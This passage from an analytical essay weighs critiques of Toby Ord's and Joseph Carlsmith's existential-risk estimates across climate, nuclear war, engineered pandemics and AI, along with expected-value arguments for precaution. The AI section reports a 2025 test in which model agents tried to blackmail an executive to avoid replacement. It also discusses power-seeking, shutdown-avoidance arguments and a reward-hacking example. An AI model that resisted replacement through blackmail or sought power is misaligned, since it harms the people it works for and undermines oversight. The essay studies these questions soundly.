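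Halstead thought runaway warming was the most plausible way for climate change to kill everyone directly. In climate models, carbon dioxide would have to pass at least 3,000 parts per million to trigger it, compared with about 415 when he wrote, and there isn't enough recoverable fossil fuel to reach that level. The planet has also been more than 17°C hotter several times without all life dying out. He built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Ord's figure is a hundred times higher and covers only one century.

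Some models predict a stable "moist greenhouse" climate with an average temperature of about 67°C, which would kill nearly everyone. One commenter argued that Halstead had treated 67°C as the point of no return, when warming of only about 10°C might start an unstoppable shift to that climate over 4 to 40 years. Halstead agreed that the passage needed revision but still thought Ord's estimate was too high.

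The commenter's objection is a direct reply because the commenter gives a mechanism and a temperature. Its strength depends on how likely such warming is. If, for illustration, there is a 1% chance that people burn all the recoverable fuel, a 1 in 6 chance (Halstead's estimate) that this causes more than 9.5°C of warming, and a 10% chance that the threshold is that low, the combined probability is 1 in 6,000. That is higher than Halstead's limit but one-sixth of Ord's figure.

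### Extinction and unrecoverable collapse

A more common reply is that evidence against extinction doesn't settle Ord's figure, because his table covers existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction. One commenter gave the example of warming helping to push humanity back to a pre-industrial state. If humanity never industrialised again, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily mined coal, that would count as an existential catastrophe even with millions of people still alive. The commenter added that Ord, as far as they remembered, doubts that a shortage of coal would prevent recovery.

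Writers on the subject often blur this distinction. The scholarly review *extinction of the human species* warns that it may use "existential risk" interchangeably with extinction risk. Kemp (2023), who had earlier joined Cremer in criticising the field's methods, argued that existing definitions of "existential" don't suit assessments of catastrophic risk, and that it makes no sense to ask whether climate change is an existential threat.

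The reply is correct, so Ord's 1 in 1,000 cannot simply be compared with Halstead's 1 in 100,000, which covers only direct extinction. But Halstead also estimated the indirect risk of existential catastrophe in the wide sense, mainly through wars that failed harvests might help to start. His best guess was again about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get above 1 in 1,000. Ord's figure is therefore at the top of the range Halstead could defend, and about 50 times the sum of Halstead's two estimates.

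Others in the movement held views closer to Ord's. Readers of the forum post *climate change problem profile* discussed a guess by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that climate change contributes about 1 in 1,000 to other existential risks. One reader objected to the attention given to extinction caused directly by climate change, arguing that essentially no serious researcher thinks it at all likely.

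Climate science alone isn't enough to estimate the remaining factor, the chance of a permanent collapse. With Halstead's 5% chance of 4°C, Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 follows if a world that hot has a 2% chance of collapsing and never recovering. If that chance is 0.02% instead, the risk is 1 in 100,000. In the economic models Halstead trusted most, 4°C does damage worth about 5% of world output, but those models leave out war. He estimated the effects of war separately, with almost no literature to draw on.

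The forum post *the most important climate change uncertainty* argues that models that exclude a phenomenon cannot give a reasonable estimate of its likelihood. It therefore doubts that economic models can provide any meaningful information about the risk of collapse, but stresses that this is no reason to think the risk very high. The argument is a good objection to confidence in Halstead's 1 in 100,000, but it does not support 1 in 1,000 in particular.

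In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord concluded that the climate risk had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice*. He explained that emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range that scientists had considered. Estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes, had also narrowed. When he wrote the book, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that sensitivity exceeded 4.5°C, and he said that much of the existential risk came from that possibility. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now considers it 95% likely that sensitivity is below 5°C.

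A commenter pointed out that Ord had covered emissions and warming but not the resulting damage. Between 2014 and 2022 the IPCC had come to expect serious harm at lower temperatures, about a degree lower for some kinds of harm. Ord agreed that this looked like a serious change for the worse and wrote that "mixed" might be a better summary. The commenter still expected the fall in likely warming to matter more.

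Most of the new evidence on climate came from Halstead, and it favours Thorstad. Defenders of Ord's figure clarified the definition, which shows that the figure could be right, but they gave little evidence for it.

### Nuclear war and Ord's unchanged figures

Ord said in the same talk that the nuclear risk had gone up. In *The Precipice* he had called a war between great powers in the 2020s "almost unthinkable", but Russia had since invaded Ukraine. The last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, and he thought stockpiles would probably grow after decades of decline. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also left the field.

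These reasons suggest that nuclear war is more likely, but they don't show that it would be an existential catastrophe. Ord acknowledged that with existing arsenals there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war to extinction, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. His 1 in 1,000 must therefore be largely an allowance for pathways that nobody has yet worked out. That may be reasonable, but relying on such an allowance comes close to conceding that the nuclear estimate lacks evidence.

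In the comments, a reader who said they used to defer to Ord estimated the chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 1 in 170 billion per year. Ord's estimate works out at about 1 in 100,000 per year, more than a million times higher, though it covers a wider class of outcomes. The reader also fitted a curve to the 33 years between 1400 and 2000 in which wars killed the largest share of humanity. Extending that curve to the death of everyone gave a chance of about 1 in 6 billion per year for extinction from any kind of war.

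Another participant doubted that anyone could trust a curve so far beyond the data, and used human height as an example. If men average 172 cm with a standard deviation of 8 cm, a bell curve makes a height of 242 cm so unlikely that no man should ever have reached it, yet several people born since 1980 have been taller. The first reader answered that the war estimate used only the most extreme years, and that the same method applied to the tallest people on record would not have excluded 242 cm.

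That is a fair defence of the method, but nuclear weapons existed for less than a tenth of those 600 years. A curve fitted to wars fought mostly with swords, muskets and artillery may be a poor guide to a war that blocks sunlight around the world. The reader allowed for famine after such a war, but gave extinction only a one in a million chance even if food production became insufficient. Judgements like this account for much of the gap between this estimate and Ord's.

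Ord gave no new numbers for any of the four risks he discussed. He explained that he had usually rounded his original figures to the nearest factor of ten and that "none of them have moved that far". His talk covers what happened after he finished the book, whereas Thorstad disputes the starting figures, so the talk can't settle whether a figure was a hundred times too high to begin with. A reader asked Ord whether he had reconsidered the analyses behind those figures, and recommended Thorstad's criticism. Ord answered several other comments, but apparently not that one.

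### Ord's case for 1 in 30

The evidence matters more for engineered pandemics, since Ord's figure is over 30 times his estimate for climate change. In the passages that Thorstad quotes at length, Ord argued roughly as follows:

1. Biotechnology is advancing quickly. The cost of reading a genome fell by a factor of 10,000 after 2007, and new tools let scientists edit genes precisely.
2. Some research makes pathogens more dangerous. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier passed H5N1 bird flu through ferrets until it could spread between mammals.
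3. Pathogens escape even from laboratories with the highest level of containment.
4. States have built large weapons programmes. The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and of plague.
5. As the techniques get cheaper, the people who can use them will eventually include some who want to kill everyone. Ord's example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas and tried to make a weapon from anthrax.
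6. International control is weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has a tiny staff and no effective way to check compliance.

Thorstad accepted most of these facts but denied that they justify an estimate of 1 in 30. In 2014 the US government commissioned a report on research like Fouchier's, which ran to a thousand pages and did not mention existential risk. The largest death toll it modelled was 80 million, about 1% of humanity. A leading expert on the Soviet programme concluded that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle, a failure that Ord left out. Thorstad also disputed the claim about Aum Shinrikyo, writing that the cult did not seek to destroy humanity. Even a group that wants to kill everyone poses an existential risk only if it has the means.

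The dispute is easier to locate if we split the figure into three steps. The percentages below are illustrations, not anyone's published estimates.

| Step, given the ones before | Ord's main evidence | Higher view | Lower view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that could cause an existential catastrophe becomes feasible to make | Rapid progress in biotechnology | 50% | 5% |
| Someone makes and releases it, deliberately or by accident | Laboratory escapes, weapons programmes, Aum Shinrikyo | 33% | 5% |
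| The outbreak causes extinction or permanent collapse | Little that is specific | 20% | 1% |
| All three | | 1 in 30 | 1 in 40,000 |

Ord's evidence makes the first two numbers in the lower view seem rather small. But it has little bearing on the last step, where the two views differ by a factor of 20. Anyone defending 1 in 30 would need to explain how an outbreak could reach isolated communities, overcome vaccines and quarantine, and leave any survivors unable to rebuild. Ord himself cites Europe's recovery from the Black Death, which suggests that survivors could rebuild.

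The forum replies contain some good objections to Thorstad, but they don't fill this gap. One commenter argued that home laboratories may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this in advance. This argument weakens Thorstad's appeal to present-day studies, which found that amateur biologists pose little threat, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the laboratories of 2085 will be.

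A sceptic elsewhere on the forum argued that without a large delivery system, a lone attacker would harm only themselves and people nearby. This argument is strong for anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person, but much weaker for smallpox or an engineered virus, which infected people would spread.

Thorstad has also complained that he has a hard time getting effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, just as viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. The same reasoning applies to biological threats today. It is correct, but people have also failed to conceive of many things that never happened. Biosecurity researchers have a better reason for being vague, since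 a detailed account of how to kill everyone could help someone try. Secrecy can explain why the public case is thin, but outsiders still can't use evidence they haven't seen.

### What biosecurity experts think

Thorstad relied on both expert opinion and gaps in Ord's argument. He wrote that most experts are "deeply skeptical" of Ord's claim, and that Ord therefore needed to give readers especially strong arguments. If that were right, it would be a powerful point, because elsewhere defenders are usually the ones who appeal to experts.

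A commenter who described themselves as a fan of Thorstad's work checked his sources for the claim that most experts doubt mass-casualty bioterrorism. They found a group of health researchers at King's College London, an expert panel convened by one of those researchers, and a paper by David Sarpong and colleagues. Thorstad had not counted the experts in the field or the share who agree. A few groups of sceptics can show that some informed people have doubts, but are not enough to establish that most of the field does.

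The commenter also objected to Thorstad's use of the 2022 forecasting tournament. Thorstad had reported that the superforecasters lowered their median estimate for extinction from an engineered pathogen from 0.1% to 0.01% during the tournament, but had not mentioned that the specialists raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. Halstead's report also cites the public forecasting site Metaculus, whose forecasts implied about a 0.7% chance that synthetic biology would kill more than 95% of humanity before 2100.

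| Forecast | Event by 2100 | Probability | How many times lower than Ord's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament specialists | Human extinction | 1% | 3 |
| Metaculus | Over 95% of people killed | 0.7% | 5 |
| Superforecasters | Human extinction | 0.01% | 330 |

Ord's figure is only about three times the specialists' median, and it also covers collapse without extinction, so the specialists don't seem deeply sceptical. Thorstad himself described the estimates of leading effective altruists, which range from 1% to 3.3%, as "a bit too high", and the specialists' median is at the bottom of that range.

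This reply succeeds against Thorstad's claim about experts and offers some support for the size of Ord's figure, though a critic can still side with the superforecasters. It is a weaker answer to the charge about evidence, because readers can't tell from a median of 1% what the specialists know about the final step in the table.

In his 2024 talk, Ord said the news on pandemics was mixed. Scientists had developed several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, though experts had expected it to take at least two years, and he was enthusiastic about cleaner indoor air and germicidal ultraviolet light. But he said that health agencies had performed badly, that governments were spending disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and that language models might help more people make dangerous pathogens.

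Ord also suggested that China would have spotted the new virus in 2019 if it had possessed metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. A commenter pointed out that Chinese scientists had used the technique on a patient admitted to hospital on 26 December 2019. Ord thanked the commenter for the correction and was puzzled that the sequencing had not led to a stronger early response. The case suggests that good detection is less useful than he had hoped if officials are slow to act on it.

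Taken together, Ord and the forum commenters added some relevant evidence about pandemics, but no revised figure and no derivation of the original one.

### Carlsmith's revision and the recent evidence on AI

Unlike Ord, Carlsmith changed his estimate. In May 2022 he added a sentence to his report's abstract saying it had risen from 5% to more than 10%. He gave no reasons there and no new probabilities for the six premises. He had already told Soares that his probability for one of the later premises might be too low. In a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he argued that people who expect to be more worried once they see advanced AI up close should be more worried now. That is a sound rule for keeping beliefs consistent, but it isn't evidence about AI.

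Small increases in the probabilities of his premises can double his total. If each of the first five premises becomes 15% more likely than he first thought, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes about 75%, the product rises from 5% to just over 10%. Readers can't tell whether he made many small changes or one large one, so the revision gives critics less to examine than the original report did.

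Ord's view of AI changed in a different way. He noted that leading systems in 2024 were language models rather than agents trained to win games, so the threat scenario he had focused on in *The Precipice* "doesn't directly apply". Language models had also been trained on vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong, so he thought the challenge was now to make AI systems care about ethics rather than to give them enough information about it. But he also described a worsening race between the largest technology companies, and he called the overall picture mixed.

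An estimate of 1 in 10 should fall if the main scenario behind it no longer directly applies, unless something else has replaced that scenario. Ord did say that people could probably build powerful agents out of language models, and companies have since done so. He also thought that models might level off near human ability because they learn from human text. By 2026 they had passed that level in some fields, including parts of mathematics.

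Defenders can now point to three kinds of evidence that were scarce when Carlsmith wrote:

- **Misaligned behaviour.** In 2023 Microsoft's search chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist, though Ord cautioned that it was simulating a persona and not really seeking vengeance. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, models from several companies worked as email agents in a fictional firm. Many of them tried to blackmail an executive who was about to have them replaced.
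- **Cyber capability.** The strongest models can find and exploit serious flaws in software with little human help.
- **Faster progress.** AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of AI research.

Evidence of progress and cyber capability is mainly relevant to whether dangerous systems are possible and how much damage they could do. It is a strong reply to a critic who calls such systems science fiction, but not to Thorstad, who already expected them. The evidence of misbehaviour is relevant to his most sceptical estimate, the 0.1% he gave to the premise about alignment difficulty.

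How much this evidence should change someone's estimate depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose such behaviour is three times as likely if that premise is true as if it is false. Carlsmith's 40% for the premise then rises to 67%, which raises his original total from 5% to nearly 9%. Thorstad's 0.1% rises to 0.3%, and his total is still below one in a million. To raise Thorstad's 0.1% to Carlsmith's original 40%, the evidence would have to be about 670 times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false.

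Contrived tests are unlikely to provide evidence that strong. A model that blackmails a fictional executive may be reproducing a familiar plot, and researchers usually design such tests to leave it few other ways to pursue its goal. The tests do show that a language model can give excellent moral advice and still behave badly as an agent. For AI, defenders have a revised figure and new evidence, but they haven't shown how the evidence leads to the figure.

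### Thorstad's argument about power-seeking

Thorstad returned to AI in June 2026 with a paper on the reasoning behind Carlsmith's alignment premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same things useful, above all power. He separates three claims that writers often run together:

1. Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
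2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control in an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, while its supporters mostly defend the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful but care about too many other things to take it by force.

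Showing that AI systems will be misaligned doesn't show that they will be dangerous either, because misalignment comes in degrees. A system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed everything. The usual examples are much milder. In one, researchers rewarded a simple agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

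Thorstad thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence because it tests what a model writes when someone asks it an ethical question, whereas the blackmail test examined what models did when they had a task and an obstacle. GPT-4o was also far behind the most capable systems by 2026. The evidence does answer the old worry that a machine would take an instruction too literally, but it leaves open Ord's question of whether a system that understands human values also cares about them.

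Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is meant to show that an agent would do better by staying switched on under most possible goals. Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these four outcomes, and each is a possible goal. A patient agent picks the outcome with the highest value. That outcome is shutdown under 6 of the goals and one of the other three states under 18, so staying on is better under three quarters of them. With 99 other states instead of three, the share would be 99%.

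In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 99 states and the rest of the world has three, the same counting method implies that about 97% of possible goals favour Dreamland. Engineers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents would do.

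He adds that the share of possible goals with some property is little evidence about the goals a trained system will have. Someone who could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady has more ways to harm her than to help her across the street. It doesn't follow that most people only narrowly avoid wanting to harm her, because upbringing doesn't produce values at random. Training an AI system doesn't either, so the important question is which values it does produce.

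These objections are convincing against the counting argument, and they strengthen the evidence charge against part of the case for AI risk. They give much less support to the level charge. Thorstad concludes that leading arguments do not establish the third claim, but that conclusion is compatible with a credence of 0.1%, 5% or 30% in the claim. His paper doesn't derive the 0.1% he once gave Carlsmith, so a defender can ask him to justify it, just as he asks Ord to justify his figures.

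The third claim may also be stronger than Carlsmith needs. It concerns a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of the misaligned systems in use seek power in harmful ways. One sufficiently capable system with extreme goals could be enough if nobody could stop it. But if such systems were rare, people would have many well-behaved ones to help contain them, so humans would be less likely to lose all control, which is Carlsmith's fifth premise. A defender who relies on a few rogue systems therefore has to explain why the others would fail to stop them.

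## The reply that small risks still warrant precaution

Defenders can also stop defending the figures. Even if Ord's estimates are a hundred times too high, they say, humanity should still do much more to avoid catastrophe. The argument has four steps:

1. An existential catastrophe would be an enormous loss.
2. There is some chance of one, and people can reduce it.
3. The expected benefit of doing so is the size of the loss multiplied by the fall in its probability, so even a tiny fall can be worth a great deal.
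4. Action is therefore worthwhile even if the published figures are far too high.

The third step is familiar from everyday life, since people wear seat belts on journeys that will almost certainly end safely. The reply is indirect because, in the fourth step, the researchers accept for the sake of argument that the estimates are too high and turn from how likely a catastrophe is to what people should do about it.

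How much action this argument supports depends on whose losses count. A modest version counts only people alive now. Also counting everyone who might live later makes the potential losses enormously larger, but requires much stronger assumptions about the future.

### Counting only people alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing disasters even if future generations don't matter. They use standard cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. An agency estimates how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death and converts this into a value per life saved. The Department of Transportation's main value for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

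Their calculation goes as follows:

1. A package of measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety.
2. The package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.
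3. Such an event would kill at least five in every nine people, so the cut would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is comfortably more than the cost.

They consider these assumptions cautious and think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut. If they also value a life at $11.8 million and discount at 3%, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

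The second step needs the most defence. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a vast number of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, which is true only if the danger is fairly high. They combine Ord's 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, which yields 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. The package then has to remove about a twentieth of the risk. If the true risk were a hundred times lower, even removing all of it would reduce the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points.

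Shulman and Thornley write that the estimates need not be perfectly accurate, and that it is often enough for the risks to "exceed some low value". We can use their own numbers to test how low that value is if we assume that the package always removes the same share of the risk, whatever its size.

| Risk of a global catastrophe this decade | Benefit, cautious assumptions | Benefit, favourable assumptions |
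|---|---|---|
| 1.85% (their figure) | $646 billion | $8,050 billion |
| 0.185% | $65 billion | $805 billion |
| 0.0185% | $6 billion | $81 billion |

On the favourable assumptions, the package is still worth its $400 billion cost if the risk is a tenth of the estimate, but not if it is a hundredth. Thorstad argues that some estimates are too high by a factor of 100 or more, so if that criticism is accepted in full, the package as a whole is not worth its cost.

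If a catastrophe would kill everyone in a country of 330 million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.3 trillion. Cutting it by one in a million is worth $3.3 billion. Both sums would justify some spending, but a $400 billion programme would be well worth its cost in the first case and would cost about 120 times what it is worth in the second. So a government that accepts the case for precaution still needs to know roughly how large the risk is before it can set a budget.

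Parts of the package avoid this difficulty because the case for them doesn't depend on the disputed estimates of extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a chance of roughly 1% a year. Lowering that chance to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, and they expect the pandemic measures to cost less than that.

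The nuclear measures are also cheap, costing no more than about $10 billion over the decade. On the cautious assumptions, cutting the risk of catastrophe by less than 0.002 percentage points would be enough to justify that cost. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, fifty times his figure for an existential catastrophe from one, and someone who doubts that such a war could end humanity can still accept that it might kill billions. The main uncertainty is whether the measures would work, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about that.

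### Why donors need a stronger argument than governments

The case for precaution may justify government spending but not private donations. American agencies will pay $7 million or more to save a life, whereas a donor can save one for about $5,000 by buying bed nets against malaria, according to a GiveWell estimate that Thorstad cites. If lives worldwide are counted, cutting the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, or $16,000 with Shulman and Thornley's preferred cut of 0.5 percentage points. Either price is low by a government's standard, but a donor who counts only present people would save more lives by buying bed nets.

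Some projects within the package would be more cost-effective than the average. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* gives a rough estimate of $1,250 per life saved for work on nuclear war, which is less than bed nets cost per life saved. The estimate assumes a 40% chance of nuclear war within a century, 5 billion deaths if one happens, and a cost of $25 billion to remove 1% of the risk. With Ord's 5% in place of the 40%, the same calculation gives $10,000 per life, which is more than bed nets cost.

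The modest version is therefore a good argument for larger public budgets, but a much weaker one for donors moving money from malaria to AI or engineered pandemics. Defenders who argue for that shift usually count future people too.

Shulman and Thornley would rather keep that argument out of government. They say that if the loss of future generations matters overwhelmingly, the state should accept extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. It might pay scientists to abandon any technology that is even slightly dangerous, train people in sealed underground colonies to rebuild civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Voters would throw out a government that tried it. Ord disagreed that longtermism must go this far, since many moral views treat it as especially bad for one generation to end humanity, whether or not they add up future lives. The reply from Shulman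 and Thornley's side was that such views don't determine how much a government should spend.

### Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars

The best-known calculation that counts future people is in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Multiplying the two percentages gives a reduction in risk of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

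Their 0.1% is a hundred times lower than Ord's figure for AI, so the calculation shows what follows if a defender accepts a much lower estimate. They then multiply the reduction in risk by each of three estimates of the number of future people. The last column of the table replaces their 0.1% with the 0.00002% that Thorstad gave as a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, though he was estimating a somewhat different event over a shorter period.

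| Expected number of future lives | Lives saved per $100, with a 0.1% risk | With a 0.00002% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 200 million |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 200 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 0.02 |

By comparison, $100 spent on bed nets saves an estimated 0.025 lives. On these figures, even using Thorstad's number hardly changes the result unless fairly few people will live in the future, in which case reducing existential risk and buying bed nets are about equally cost-effective.

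The inputs are weak, as Greaves and MacAskill partly admit when they write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates of how much AI safety work achieves. Their 1% is a judgement, and if the money achieved nothing, the expected benefit would be zero however many future people there were. The calculation also assumes that if people avoid a catastrophe this century, humanity will have a vast future. Their low estimate of 10¹⁸ lives would follow, for example, from a one in a billion credence that humanity fills the solar system for 100 million centuries. If Ord's 1 in 6 risk applied every century, humanity would have about one chance in 83 million of lasting even 100 centuries.

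### The time of perils

Thorstad attacks this weakness. If the danger stays high, preventing a catastrophe this century only delays it. In his simplest model, removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, so a cut of one percentage point is worth less to a pessimist than to an optimist. If the risk in later centuries stays at its original level, lowering this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

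*High risk, low reward*, the published version of the paper, compares two people. One has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but can expect a long life afterwards, and so should go to great lengths to survive the weekend. The other faces the same daily risk for a whole year, will almost certainly die before it ends, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

A defender who believes in high present risk can escape this only by holding that humanity is in the first situation, which is the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad works out what it would add. Let the risk be *r* per century for *N* centuries, and let *S* be the value of the safe future that follows. If a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and a century is worth *v*, the project's value is

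*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed *v*. Nearly all the potential value lies in the second term, which covers the safe centuries. The table shows the value, in centuries like the present one, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
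|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period must therefore be short and the later risk must be very low. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting this are weak. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad says they don't explain why it would or how wisdom would reduce the risk by so much. If all countries acted as one, for instance, a large nation with 5% of the world's people would have about twenty times as great a stake in preventing extinction, but pessimists need risk to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

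The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since equipment that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but those account for very little of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate.

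These are good objections to the arguments Thorstad discusses. But in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage the risks, because the question is too large for one paper. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to end in this way, if it ends at all. The omission leaves a large gap in his argument, although his opponents still have to explain why such an authority would be safe and permanent.

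A defender who concedes that the estimates are too high also has less need to argue that the danger will fall dramatically. If the risk stays at about 1 in 100,000 per century, humanity can expect to last about 100,000 centuries. If each century is also worth more than the last by a fixed amount, removing this century's risk is worth 100,000 centuries, compared with six at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. Thorstad therefore thinks many participants in the debate have been arguing for their opponents' side. However, a smaller risk also leaves less for any project to remove.

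### What follows if the hypothesis is probably false?

In the abstract of a 2022 working paper, Thorstad wrote that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false" and concluded that high existential risk may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing that risk. Yetter-Chappell objected in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (October 2025) that a hypothesis can be probably false and still determine the expected value. He argued that a critic who wants to show that the stakes are low has to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely.

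Thorstad's formula supports this. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger never ends. With a 1% credence in the hypothesis, the expected value is about 160 centuries. The hypothesis contributes more than half of the total unless credence in it is below about 1 in 160,000. Thorstad's arguments may well justify a credence under 50%, and perhaps under 5%, but they don't justify one anywhere near as low as 1 in 160,000.

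The published paper calls the hypothesis "not well supported", which is more careful than "probably false" but leaves the same gap in the argument. Yetter-Chappell is right about the inference. One forum participant, who doubted that Thorstad had misunderstood expected value, reread the paper and agreed that it doesn't clearly make the point.

A commenter on Yetter-Chappell's essay then objected that the charge of overconfidence applies to both sides. Giving the time of perils a credence of 10 to the power of −20 sounds absurdly sure, but so does giving it 10%, the commenter argued, because that implies that extinction in some distant century is almost impossible if humanity gets that far. The commenter later withdrew the objection, having realised that the risk needn't collapse. It could be 1 in 50 in the 50th century and 1 in 1,000 in the 1,000th, which is a modest estimate for a species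 that has already survived so long.

The commenter conceded too much. If the risk in century *N* is 1/*N* from the second century on, humanity's chance of surviving through century *N* is also 1/*N*. The expected number of centuries over the next billion years is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or only about 17. The future becomes enormous if each century is also worth more than the last, or if the risk falls faster, so anyone who argues that the stakes are astronomical has to make one of those claims as well.

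### Bentham's Bulldog and the size of the discount

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar argument with larger numbers on 7 December 2025. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk to almost nothing, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill humanity first. These two assumptions make preventing a catastrophe 100 times less valuable. But if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and dividing it by 100 leaves 10⁴⁶. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that Thorstad needs to lower the value by many orders of magnitude, but his corrections lower it by a few at most.

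Thorstad's own best guesses can imply much larger corrections than that. He cites demographers who expect birth rates to stay low and project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. MacAskill had imagined a future with about two million times as many. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even a 1% chance of a society that tries to fill the universe with people preserves a hundredth of the original value. This is the right way to calculate under Yetter-Chappell's principle, because the most likely projection isn't the expected one. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the 1%, which the post supports with little more than the remark that such a future isn't outrageously improbable.

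The post's argument from infinite value is less convincing. Bentham's Bulldog says that any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number infinite. A commenter pointed out that some chance of infinite value would remain whichever action people chose. If every option has infinite expected value, the calculation can't rank AI safety above bed nets.

Another commenter observed that the case had become more complicated. The original argument was that dangerous technology might prevent many people from living, so we should make it safer. The case now also depends on a technology that can remove nearly all other dangers and a society that uses its safety to create vast numbers of people. Many donors who accepted the original argument may not accept the new one.

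### Naming rival futures and repeating small chances

Thorstad replied on 26 December with his post on the nontrivial probability gambit. He compared the gambit to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The classic objection is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. One can name such possibilities endlessly, and also endlessly name wonderful or terrible futures that might follow if humanity survived.

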